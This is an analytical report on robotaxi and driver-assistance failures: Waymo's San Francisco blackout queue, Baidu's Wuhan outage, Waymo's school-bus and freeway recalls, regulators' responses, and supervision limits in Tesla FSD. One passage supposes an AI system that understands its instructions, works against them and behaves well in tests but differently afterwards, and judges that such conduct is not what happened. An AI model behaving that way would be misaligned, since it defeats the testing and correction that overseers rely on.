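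The city's evidence is patchy because its staff had more urgent work than documenting robotaxi incidents. SFMTA found 42 incidents between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the Saturday before. Seven of the 42 involved blocked public transport vehicles, one of which was delayed by 41 minutes. The agency concedes that it is hard to separate the effect of the stranded cars from that of the blackout. Calls to the hotline are easier to attribute to the cars. Dispatchers made 31 of them, lasting two hours and 36 minutes in total, and one staff member spent 53 minutes on a single call, mostly on hold. 911 calls that day were about 40 per cent above average.

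### How a queue grows

Waymo blames a backlog of requests, and simple arithmetic shows how quickly one can build up. If *c* agents are on duty and each needs *s* minutes to deal with a request, together they clear *c*/*s* requests a minute. Waits usually stay short while fewer requests than that arrive. Once more arrive, the backlog grows every minute by the difference, and the wait for a new request, in minutes, is roughly the backlog divided by *c*/*s*.

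In an invented example, 70 agents take 30 seconds per request, so they can handle *c*/*s* = 70/0.5 = 140 requests a minute. If 200 arrive every minute, the backlog grows by 60 a minute. Within five minutes, the wait for a new request passes two minutes, long enough to count as a stoppage event. After ten minutes, 600 cars are waiting, and the wait for a new request is 600/140 minutes, or a little over four.

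How long delays last after a short surge depends on the agents' spare capacity. If arrivals drop to 20 a minute, the agents clear the 600 waiting cars in five minutes. If arrivals drop only to 130 a minute, which is still within the agents' capacity, clearing the backlog takes an hour.

In a real fleet, the backlog cannot exceed the number of cars on the road, because a car that is already waiting does not send a second request. At that limit, every car is standing still. The agents may also become slower as the streets fill up. If each request took 45 seconds instead of 30, the same 70 people would clear only about 93 requests a minute, and the backlog in the example would grow by 107 a minute instead of 60.

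The order in which agents take requests also matters. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who works on automated driving, points to pictures from San Francisco of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. An agent who helps the car at the back of such a row achieves nothing until the one in front moves. Smith suspected that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can make delays escalate beyond what the shortage of people alone would cause, though he was speculating before Waymo had given its explanation.

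At the March hearing, Bilal Mahmood, a city supervisor, asked how Waymo could justify relying on operators in the Philippines during an emergency. Chinmay Jain, Waymo's head of product management, replied that their location had made no difference, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Jain is probably right, since the extra signal delay is tiny compared with a wait of several minutes. It matters more how many agents Waymo could call in and how fast, but the company would not give those figures.

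Elon Musk noted that the outage had not affected Tesla's robotaxis in San Francisco, which had human drivers on board. With a driver in each car, the number of helpers grows with the fleet and no car has to wait for help, but the company gives up most of the savings that driverless cars are supposed to bring.

### Wuhan: a system failure

On 31 March 2026, robotaxis also stopped across Wuhan, in central China. They belonged to Baidu's Apollo Go service, which had more than 1,000 cars in the city. The stoppages began at 8:57 pm, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reports that a traffic police officer put the number affected at 100 or more.

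One passenger, Lu Guanggu, was on an elevated section of a ring road when his car stopped. He called customer service repeatedly, but nobody answered. After half an hour, an automated message in the car cited a "network issue". He could open the doors but stayed inside because traffic was passing so close. Wang (2026) reports in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* that Lu's journey, normally 20 minutes, took nearly two hours. Other vehicles rear-ended some of the stopped cars, but police reported no injuries.

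Results varied for other passengers who pressed the emergency button. One got through in about ten seconds, heard there was a network fault and left the car, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). Another pressed the button several times, but the system hung up, and the passenger then had to call customer service more than 20 times, according to the Chinese portal 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026).

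The public still knows little about the cause. The police's preliminary finding was "system failure". Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought the cars had more likely lost contact with Baidu's central system than suffered a fault in the driving software. A commentary published a hundred days later, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), presents this as settled and adds that the lost connection triggered each car's minimal-risk stop. This fits the messages passengers received, but it isn't an official finding. In April a city transport official promised to publish the results of the investigation. In early September, FintecDaily reported that Baidu had still not disclosed the specific cause or what it had changed.

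The two events call for different remedies. In San Francisco the requests reached the agents, but there were too few agents to answer them, so extra staff would have shortened the queue. If the connection failed in Wuhan, extra staff at Baidu would not have helped, because their instructions could not have reached the cars. The cars would have needed a second connection, or software able to park them safely without one.

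A draft compulsory Chinese standard, completed in June 2026, takes the second approach. According to 凤凰网, it requires an automated car to work out a reasonable course of action with its own systems whenever communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. Depending on how regulators interpret "fails", the rule could also cover a car whose request is still waiting in a queue.

Baidu suspended the service throughout Wuhan the day after the failure, and the Chinese authorities stopped issuing new robotaxi licences, according to Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026). Apollo Go resumed in three outlying districts in early August.

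### Is a stopped car out of control?

For a single car, stopping is usually a sensible response to uncertainty, because a stationary car does less damage than a moving one whose software has misread the scene. The minimal risk condition is based on this idea, but a car can come to a stable stop in the fast lane of a ring road as well as in a parking bay. Zhu said the Wuhan cars should ideally have pulled over to the roadside.

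Smith has campaigned for four years to add a minimum requirement to the SAE standard's definition of the condition. He also says that a car that pauses in a live lane to wait for remote help, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at Level 3, where a person must be ready to take over, instead of Level 4. Waymo could answer that its agents never took over the driving and that nearly all its cars drove on by themselves. But the cars at the dark junctions depended on a person being free to answer, which Level 4 is supposed to make unnecessary. Smith's argument seems sound for those cars, though not for Waymo's ordinary driving.

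Both companies kept institutional control, so neither event was a loss of control in the AI safety sense. Waymo suspended its service within an hour of the surge and had most of it running again the next day. Baidu kept its cars off Wuhan's roads for four months.

For a time, people lost the ability to intervene. When a robotaxi is in their way, San Francisco's firefighters first try hand signals. If that fails, they talk to the company through the car's outside speaker. If the company can't move the car remotely, it can release the car for a firefighter to drive away. Each step takes a crew member away from the emergency, and the speaker only helps if somebody at the company answers.

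The cars also failed to serve human purposes, even though they did what they were programmed to do. The designers wanted a car to wait when it was unsafe to cross. Presumably they also wanted ambulances to get through, but the rule for waiting did not depend on what was behind the car. TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) makes a similar criticism of Baidu's "safe stop", which may not have been designed for the effect on traffic when many cars stop together.

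Many cars stop together because they run the same software and so react alike to a strange situation, according to Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of automated vehicles. Human drivers react in different ways, so they rarely all make the same mistake. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables many units that were supposed to fail independently. Yoshida's *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* reports Koopman's point that a success rate of 98 per cent still leaves 20 cars in trouble out of 1,000. That may be tolerable if the failures are spread over a week, but it is far worse if all 20 cars stop at junctions on the same evening. Shared software also lets a company correct the fault in every car with one update.

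### Koopman's criticism and Waymo's fixes

Koopman told Fortune that the blackout exposed an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software. He said Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars began to have problems, and asked what would have happened in an earthquake. He later told Insurance Journal (*Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025) that regulators would be "derelict" if they did not demand proof that companies could handle an earthquake.

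Waymo replied that the scale of the outage had created a "unique challenge". The company said in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It explained that it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution during its early deployment and was now adapting them to a larger fleet. It told the commission in its filing that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for new rules to address.

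The 7,000 crossings support the claim that the software could usually handle a dark junction, but they don't rule out Koopman's concern, because the queue depends on how many requests arrive each minute. When there are many crossings, requests from even a small share of them can overwhelm the agents. Waymo's admission about its old precaution also suggests that the software was part of the problem, because engineers had written a rule that worked for a small fleet and hadn't updated it in time.

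Koopman's point about timing is partly right. By Waymo's account, requests surged at about 5 pm, 55 minutes before it suspended the service. Suspending it at 5 pm would have come before the city dispatched the delayed ambulance and the firefighters bound for Grant Avenue. But the cars would still have had to return through the same dark junctions, so an earlier suspension might have reduced the blockages without preventing all of them. The hotline failure is harder to excuse, because dispatchers had already called it five times without an effective response during an emergency in June 2025. Waymo dealt with that earlier problem only after the mayor sent a text.

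Since the blackout, Waymo has set up an internal alert for a sudden rise in requests about dark traffic signals. It can also mark an area as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context and reduces the confirmations they need. In the invented example, the same 70 agents could avoid a queue if requests fell from 200 a minute to 100. At 200 a minute, the company would need 100 agents. Waymo told the March hearing that it had also improved its staffing for major incidents and its hotline training, but did not disclose how many people it had added.

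The main fix therefore gives people a smaller part in the decision to cross. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, defended this approach, saying the cars could have avoided the jams if Waymo had let them proceed without the extra check. This is reasonable for dark junctions, since a human check that arrives five minutes late protects nobody and blocks the road. But it also means relying more on the software, and if the software is wrong, it may be wrong in every car at once.

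Better handling of dark signals would not have helped Waymo on the night of 4 July 2026. After the fireworks, dozens of its cars got stuck in heavy traffic in the Presidio, a park by the Golden Gate Bridge, and some ran out of power and needed towing. Many people nearby lost mobile phone service. In ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026), Koopman said that a car without communications cannot get help, and that a few dozen assistants cannot free 100 cars at once.

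On 18 November 2026, a storm flooded streets in San Francisco, and several robotaxis caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). This time Waymo had followed the forecast and reduced its fleet in advance, then paused the service at about 11 am, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). That is closer to what Koopman had recommended, although a company can't prepare for an earthquake the way it can for a storm.

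A severe earthquake could combine the problems of San Francisco and Wuhan. Dark traffic signals and damaged roads could cause a surge of requests for help while the network that carries them fails. San Francisco wants the state to make robotaxi companies write emergency plans suited to the size of their fleets and test those plans with the city. Koopman proposes a full rehearsal on the streets, like the emergency exercise that American airports must hold every three years. The city's emergency and fire departments have also asked Waymo to connect their "avoid the area" messages to its software, so that its cars stay away from emergency scenes. At the March hearing, Waymo's representative said he could not commit to that.

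## Do driverless cars obey traffic rules, police and regulators?

A robotaxi that blocks a junction usually causes delay, not injury. To judge whether driverless cars do what people want, we also need to know how often they hurt somebody and whether they stop for signs, school buses and police officers. Waymo is the only company with enough public data to judge. Its crash record is very good, but its record on following directions is much weaker.

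### Crashes compared with human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance. It publishes the first three results below as differences and percentages, so the totals are approximations calculated from those figures.

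| Type of crash | Human benchmark | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Injury, involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Injury, involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Injury, vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

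The human figures come from police crash records and mileage data for the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and raises the number of human injury crashes because an estimated 32 per cent are not reported to police. The second adjustment helps Waymo slightly. Without it, the human rate would fall from 3.77 injury crashes per million miles to about 2.56, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74 per cent lower.

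The result for serious crashes is less precise, since it is based on about three events. Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because it considers its mileage too low for one.

In January 2026, Zipper's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* answered that nobody knows. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* disagreed, but an analyst interviewed for the article conceded that the numbers would be more credible if they did not come from Waymo. Six months later, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, published its own comparison.

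For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the official descriptions of 736 crashes of Level 4 cars between 2021 and 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They counted 64 crashes that met this test in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68 per cent lower than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. The rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower, close to Waymo's own figure, although the researchers allowed for unreported crashes differently, by leaving minor incidents out of Waymo's total instead of adding an estimate to the human one.

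According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, it was 4 per cent higher. The San Francisco figure probably understates the benefit, because Waymo's cars drove mostly in the dense city, while the human drivers in the comparison also drove in Oakland and other surrounding areas. Waymo's cars had three crashes with cyclists, about as many as human drivers would have had, but three are too few to establish a rate. Waymo's later figures cover five times the distance.

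Teoh and his colleagues found that 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody inside, which leaves fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes with airbag deployments have fallen by about as much as injury crashes. The researchers also caution that crashing less often than human drivers does not make a car "safe", because the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* discusses a stricter standard that Waymo also uses, a hypothetical driver who is sober and always watching the road. That standard is a fair test of the software, but the average driver is the better comparison for deciding whether a city is better off with robotaxis, because robotaxis would replace average drivers.

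In New York, though, robotaxis would partly replace professional drivers. A study from Hunter College and the campaign group Open Plans concluded that Waymo's rate of crashes causing death or serious injury was 1.5 times that of the city's for-hire drivers. *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* (Miller, 2026) showed that this conclusion rested on little evidence. A third of the statistical case came from one crash, in which a Tesla travelling at 98 mph hit a line of cars at a red light and pushed one of them into an empty Waymo. Gothamist later reported that the researchers had acknowledged discrepancies in the city's data. Comparing Waymo with professional drivers is still a good idea, but Waymo says that no public data exist to do it properly.

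None of these results can be extended to Tesla or Zoox. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) points out that neither company publishes the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate.

### Does a lower crash rate mean more control?

Driverless cars could arguably increase human control over what happens on the road. People want to cross a road unhurt, and legislators pass traffic laws mainly for that purpose. A driver directly controls one car, but society has little control over whether that driver drinks, speeds or reads a text message. Waymo's engineers can decide once that no car in the fleet will exceed the speed limit. If far fewer people then get hurt, human decisions will have shaped traffic more than they did when everyone drove for themselves.

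The objection is that safety and control are different things. A chauffeur who never crashes but ignores his passenger's directions is driving safely, but the passenger does not control him. Control without safety also happens, as when a commander carries out a massacre with a weapon she controls.

Both sides are partly right, because avoiding injury is one of several things people want from driverless cars. Waymo's crash record is strong evidence that its cars avoid injuring people, but poor evidence about whether they follow directions, since a car that drives past a stopped school bus without hitting a child adds nothing to the crash count. The comparisons also leave out freeways, where some of Waymo's most serious failures to follow directions took place.

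### School buses

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out. This was the first known case of a fault that Waymo later described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus might calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on.

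Media reports prompted NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo sent corrected software to all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall on 10 December. Police had issued 12 citations that Waymo linked to the fault, but there were no collisions.

Austin's school district had meanwhile documented 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses. The district complained that one car had passed a bus while a student was still in the road, and that Waymo's updates were "clearly not working as intended", according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. It asked Waymo to stop operating at times when children were getting on and off buses. Tanya Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, wrote to Waymo to ask whether it would comply. Waymo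 refused because it considered its software fixes sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

The violations continued into 2026. On 12 January, a car passed a bus after a remote agent had wrongly told it that the bus's signals were off, and NTSB lists another incident two days later, with a bus on a route for children with special needs. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether an earlier recall worked, numbered RQ26006 in The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. It covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo finished installing the fix on 17 November 2025, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026).

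This shows that the fix did not end the problem, though it may have reduced it. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete, and the query opened about 50 weeks after that. Even excluding the summer holidays, the later period was long enough for most of the incidents to have happened then at a much lower weekly rate. The fix also could not have prevented a remote agent from giving a wrong answer. To tell whether the fix helped, NHTSA would need to know how many stopped school buses the cars met before and after it, and how many they passed.

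### Closed lanes and hand signals

Waymo has had a similar problem on freeways. On 18 May 2026, its cars drove into active construction zones, and the company paused freeway rides. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) records that Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles in June. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the company told the regulator about more than a dozen such incursions and resumed freeway service later in the year.

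On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, on Interstate 280, another Waymo car came up behind police cars that were holding back traffic in all lanes, a procedure called a traffic break. It pulled onto the shoulder to get past, and an officer had to swerve in front of it to slow it down.

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes two recalls that Waymo issued later that month, each covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes, which Waymo's cars entered eight times between 1 October and 6 November and three more times on 9 November, without collisions or injuries. For now, the remedy is to keep the cars off freeways. The other recall concerns cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. At the end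 of November, Waymo was still working on a remedy.

The problem with hand signals is harder to contain than the one with closed freeway lanes. A company can keep its cars off freeways, but officers may direct traffic at any city junction, often because something has gone wrong there. Waymo's cars are still driving on city streets.

### Misreading an order and defying it

A car that drives around the police is disobedient only if it understands their order and acts against it anyway. A car that enters a closed lane because its software failed to recognise a row of cones as a closure has misread the order. The car at the traffic break may also have misread the order, by treating the patrol cars as slow traffic to overtake, but the video alone is not enough to tell.

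The school-bus fault fits the distinction less neatly, because the cars had recognised the bus and stopped for it. Waymo even wrote in its report that the system "reasoned that it should proceed". But engineers had written both of the rules involved, one for waiting for school buses and one for keeping out of their way, and the August release let the second override the first when it shouldn't have. The engineers responded by changing the order of priority. Nothing in the report suggests that the software had a purpose of its own that conflicted with theirs.

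The remedy for a failure depends on its cause. Better recognition of cones and hand signals should prevent misreadings, and a clearer order of priority should resolve conflicts between rules. Neither would be enough for a system that understood its instructions and worked against them, because it might behave well in tests and differently afterwards. That would be much closer to what AI safety researchers mean by loss of control. Ordinary causes, such as unusual road layouts, new software releases and a remote agent's mistake, seem enough to explain Waymo's repeated failures after fixes, though these could look like defiance from outside.

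Human drivers often defy the rules. Five of them passed the school bus in Austin on 12 January, and at least some probably knew they had to stop. The clearest refusal on Waymo's side also came from people, the managers who understood the school district's request and turned it down.

A self-driving car that enters a closed lane because it misread the closure has still failed to do what people intended, and it can kill a road worker there just as easily as one that detected the closure and drove in anyway.

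### How quickly the authorities acted

On 11 November, five days after the incident at the traffic break, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. The order covers commercial service and driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The public did not learn of the order until 17 November. A DMV spokesperson called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" and said the ban would last until Waymo showed it had corrected the problem, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026).

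Waymo appears to have complied with the order. Rivers mentions no closed-lane incident after 9 November, two days before the order took effect. The order also influenced service outside California, where the DMV has no authority. By 17 November, Waymo had withdrawn from freeways in its other markets, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Neither the company nor the DMV has given a date for driverless cars to return.

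In 2023, California went further with Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors owned. On 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and then dragged her as it tried to pull over. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, with immediate effect. Two days later, Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide. It never brought driverless rides back to California, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business at the end of 2024.

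Cruise's case also shows how much regulators depend on what a company tells them. They can withdraw a fleet in a day, but only after they learn what happened. NHTSA later reached a settlement with Cruise because the company had not fully reported the crash.

China's government suspended new licences for driverless cars nationwide in response to the Wuhan outage of March 2026, according to S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses*. The freeze limits growth but doesn't remove cars that already have licences. Baidu itself took its Wuhan fleet off the road. It is hard to establish from outside China exactly when the freeze took effect and whether it is still in force.

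### When a fix does not hold

Waymo's record suggests that the authorities are much better at restricting or withdrawing driverless cars than at getting their faults corrected. California got driverless Waymo cars off its freeways within a week. But the DMV told KQED (*'Hazard to Public Safety'*) that the May incidents had led to restrictions and corrective actions before the November incidents occurred, so those measures had not solved the problem. The school-bus recall also failed to fix the problem it was meant to address.

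Waymo delivered the corrections to more than 3,000 cars in 12 days. No authority could correct that many human drivers so quickly. It was much harder to know whether the new software would work in situations the engineers had not thought of. Fast updates can also spread mistakes, as when the August release caused a whole fleet to drive past school buses.

Failed fixes do weaken institutional control, because a regulator that can't rely on a repair must either accept the fault or ban the cars from the places where it occurs. A freeway ban is tolerable, since the cars can take another route. NHTSA would have a harder choice if the fault with hand signals persisted, because the only comparable restriction would be to ban the cars from city streets, which would also end the reduction in crashes they bring.

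The authorities have also been slow to check whether fixes work. NHTSA opened its query about the school-bus recall almost a year after Waymo finished the update and nearly ten months after the 12 January incident. In that time, noticing that the problem had continued was left largely to a school district with cameras on its buses.

Regulators do not fully control human drivers either. Fines and licence suspensions have not stopped people from illegally passing school buses, and Waymo's safety board considered how often they do so before deciding on the recall. If Waymo's cars pass fewer buses per encounter than people do, society may have more control over this behaviour than before, even after a failed fix. Neither Waymo nor NHTSA has published the rate needed to make that comparison.

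### Federal rules for how the cars behave

The United States does not yet have a national standard for how well a driverless car must drive. NHTSA can investigate and press for a recall once a pattern of failures emerges. In July 2026, its head, Jonathan Morrison, said the agency was working on requirements for the "behavioral competencies" of automated vehicles and tests to measure them, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The agency plans to ask the public and the industry for comments first and wants final rules before President Trump's term ends in January 2029.

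Morrison wants standards objective enough for a manufacturer to know "with certainty" whether its vehicle complies. Without waiting for the new rules, he has told companies to stop their cars from interfering with emergency crews and planned to meet them about it. Meanwhile, NHTSA is removing requirements that assume a human driver, such as the requirement for a brake pedal. Those changes are simpler to write and further along than the new standards, so cars without manual controls may become common before there is any federal test of how they behave.

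Objective tests could detect some of these failures. An examiner can set up a closed lane, a school bus with its stop arm out or an officer giving hand signals, and see what the car does. But the software keeps changing, so a Waymo car that passed a school-bus test in July 2025 might have failed it in September, after the new release. To catch such a fault, regulators would have to require companies to repeat the tests for each major software release, not only when they introduce a new vehicle.

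## Does a driver who supervises an automated car still control it?

Unlike robotaxis, most cars with automated driving need someone inside to watch the road. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes, changes lanes and responds to traffic lights, while the person behind the wheel watches and takes over if it makes a mistake. Tesla classes FSD as SAE Level 2, so that person is still the driver. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), which opened a federal investigation, estimates that about 2.9 million Teslas have the system. It describes the driver as "fully responsible at all times", including for obeying traffic laws. Autopilot, Tesla's older system, controls the car's speed and keeps it in its lane, and the driver is responsible in the same way.

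A driver can still override the software by turning the wheel or pressing a pedal. The driver is less certain to intervene when needed, because that depends on noticing the software's mistake in time.

### Why watching is harder than driving

People who watch software drive have less to do than people who drive themselves, so their attention drifts. George and colleagues, summarising earlier research, link the change from active control to passive monitoring with lower vigilance and slower reactions. Drivers also come to trust the system more, since every uneventful trip gives them some reason to expect another. Researchers use the term *automation complacency* for people checking a system less because it has worked so far.

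Better software can make drivers more complacent, which can lead to more crashes. Suppose a car makes one dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and a wary driver catches 99 per cent of them. The car then crashes once every 100,000 miles. An update reduces the mistakes to one every 10,000 miles, but the driver relaxes and catches only 80 per cent. The car now crashes once every 50,000 miles, twice as often as before, even though the software makes a tenth as many mistakes. If the driver still caught 95 per cent, the car would crash half as often as before the update. The safety of a supervised car therefore depends on both how often the software makes mistakes and how often the driver catches them.

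Taking over also takes time, because the driver has to see that something is wrong and understand it before steering or braking. At 30 metres a second, about 67 mph, a driver who needs three seconds to react travels 90 metres before steering or braking.

If the software in a car travelling at about 67 mph misses a stationary lorry 100 metres ahead, an alert driver who brakes hard after one second, slowing by 7 metres per second every second, stops about 6 metres short of it. A driver who takes three seconds to brake equally hard has only 10 metres left and hits the lorry at about 62 mph.

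Three seconds is a realistic estimate of how long a driver needs to take over from an automated system. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 studies and found a mean of about 2.7 seconds, though the averages in individual experiments ranged from under one second to nearly 20. Many of those experiments measured the time from a warning. When a Level 2 system fails without a warning, the driver must first notice the failure.

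### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied operators of industrial plants, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers automate a task because they think people are unreliable, but leave people the parts they could not work out how to automate. This leaves the operator to watch for faults and take over when one occurs.

People are poor at monitoring automation. Bainbridge cited vigilance research which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Taking over demands more skill than normal operation because something has already gone wrong, yet the operator has had less practice. Bainbridge wrote that even experienced operators may become inexperienced after years of monitoring.

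Her argument about lost practice applies only partly to today's Tesla drivers. Most learned to drive by hand, many still do so on some trips, and the right response to a mistake is often just to brake. The argument will matter more for people who use such a system from their first year of driving. Her argument about watching applies fully, and may even be stronger for cars than for plants, because plant operators often have minutes to diagnose a fault, and their employers can train them for it and limit their shifts.

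### Eyes on the road

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested whether drivers who look attentive are ready to act. On a test track, 76 people supervised a car that steered and kept its distance from the car ahead without error for about half an hour. The car ahead then moved aside to reveal a stationary obstacle, either a dummy car or a large bag, and the automation did not respond. Twenty-one drivers, or 28 per cent, hit the obstacle even though they were looking at it. The researchers had told drivers about the system's limits, and reminders had kept their eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but some of them still did not expect to have to act.

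The way a car divides steering between the driver and the software may help keep drivers ready. The simulator experiment with the undetected motorcyclist, by George and colleagues, also compared drivers' reaction times when they shared the steering with the software and when control switched back and forth.

With shared steering, people reacted 1.33 standard deviations faster, a large difference. They intervened more often, used less peak force and kept slightly more time between themselves and a collision. The researchers suggest that continuous involvement keeps drivers engaged, whereas occasional handovers let their attention drift. Some of the difference in reaction time may come from the measurement, since the researchers used a different signal to detect the driver's response in each arrangement.

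Drivers who reacted later reported feeling more in control, contrary to the researchers' prediction. The researchers suggest that a late correction has to be larger, and that a large correction may feel more like being in charge.

These drivers knew that the software might fail, and it failed on all eight automated runs, within about 14 minutes of driving. The test-track study is closer to ordinary use because it surprised people only once, after a long period without trouble. Neither experiment can show what happens to someone whose car has worked without trouble for a year.

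### What driver monitoring changes

Manufacturers try to keep drivers attentive with sensors and warnings. AgriNews (2023) reported that Tesla's early system checked for hands on the steering wheel and that some drivers found it easy to fool. A camera pointed at the driver's face can check where the driver is looking, but not whether the driver expects to brake.

In December 2023, after a long federal investigation, Tesla recalled about two million cars because Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". Auto Dealer Today reports that the investigation found at least 13 fatal crashes in which "foreseeable driver misuse" apparently played a role. If a company can foresee that many drivers will stop paying attention, their inattention is partly a design problem.

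The recall updated Tesla's software to strengthen the controls meant to keep drivers engaged. According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 cars, or nearly 99 per cent, by the end of 2025. However, PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports at least 20 crashes involving cars that already had the update. When NHTSA's testers obscured the cabin camera, they could not identify any difference in when warnings began between the old and new software.

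That test doesn't rule out that the update helped when the driver was clearly visible, and 20 crashes are hard to interpret without the number of miles driven. Still, this evidence and the test-track result suggest monitoring can change where people look and put their hands more reliably than it changes whether they are ready to take over.

### Mistakes that leave no time

Even a driver who never looks away may be unable to correct some of the car's mistakes. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether unexpected moves by Tesla's FSD software "forestall the driver's supervision". It began with 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six of the crashes, a Tesla had entered a junction against a red light, and in some incidents the car had first come to a complete stop. In others, the car moved into an oncoming lane with little warning to the driver.

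Low speed does not always give the driver more time to react. When an automated car stops correctly at a red light, the driver has good reason to think it has detected the light. If the car then pulls away, accelerating at 2 metres per second squared, it moves 9 metres in three seconds, probably into the path of crossing traffic.

A second investigation concerns glare, fog and dust. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD failed to detect that its cameras were impaired, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's analysis found that a later update might have affected three of the nine.

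It is fair to expect drivers to take extra care in fog and glare, which they can see, but they can't see how badly the conditions have affected the cameras. In July 2026, NHTSA told Tesla in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD was impaired or that they were responsible for intervening.

NHTSA had upgraded this inquiry in March to an engineering analysis of 3.2 million cars, a step it must take before it can seek a recall, according to *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* (Chakraborty, 2026). Electrek, an electric-vehicle news site, counted three federal FSD inquiries then running: this one, the one on traffic violations, and another on how Tesla reports crashes.

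### Who was driving at the moment of the crash?

Crash reports do not always show whether the driver or the software was in control. On 22 August 2026, a Tesla in New Jersey crossed the grass median of a highway and killed Phillip Eastman, who was driving the other way. Police said the Tesla's driver had lost control. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, found that Tesla's report to NHTSA listed the driver assistance as "Verified Engaged". But the reporting rule covers systems that were on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact, and a car moving at 30 metres a second travels 900 metres in that time. The entry alone therefore does not prove that the software was steering when the car left the road.

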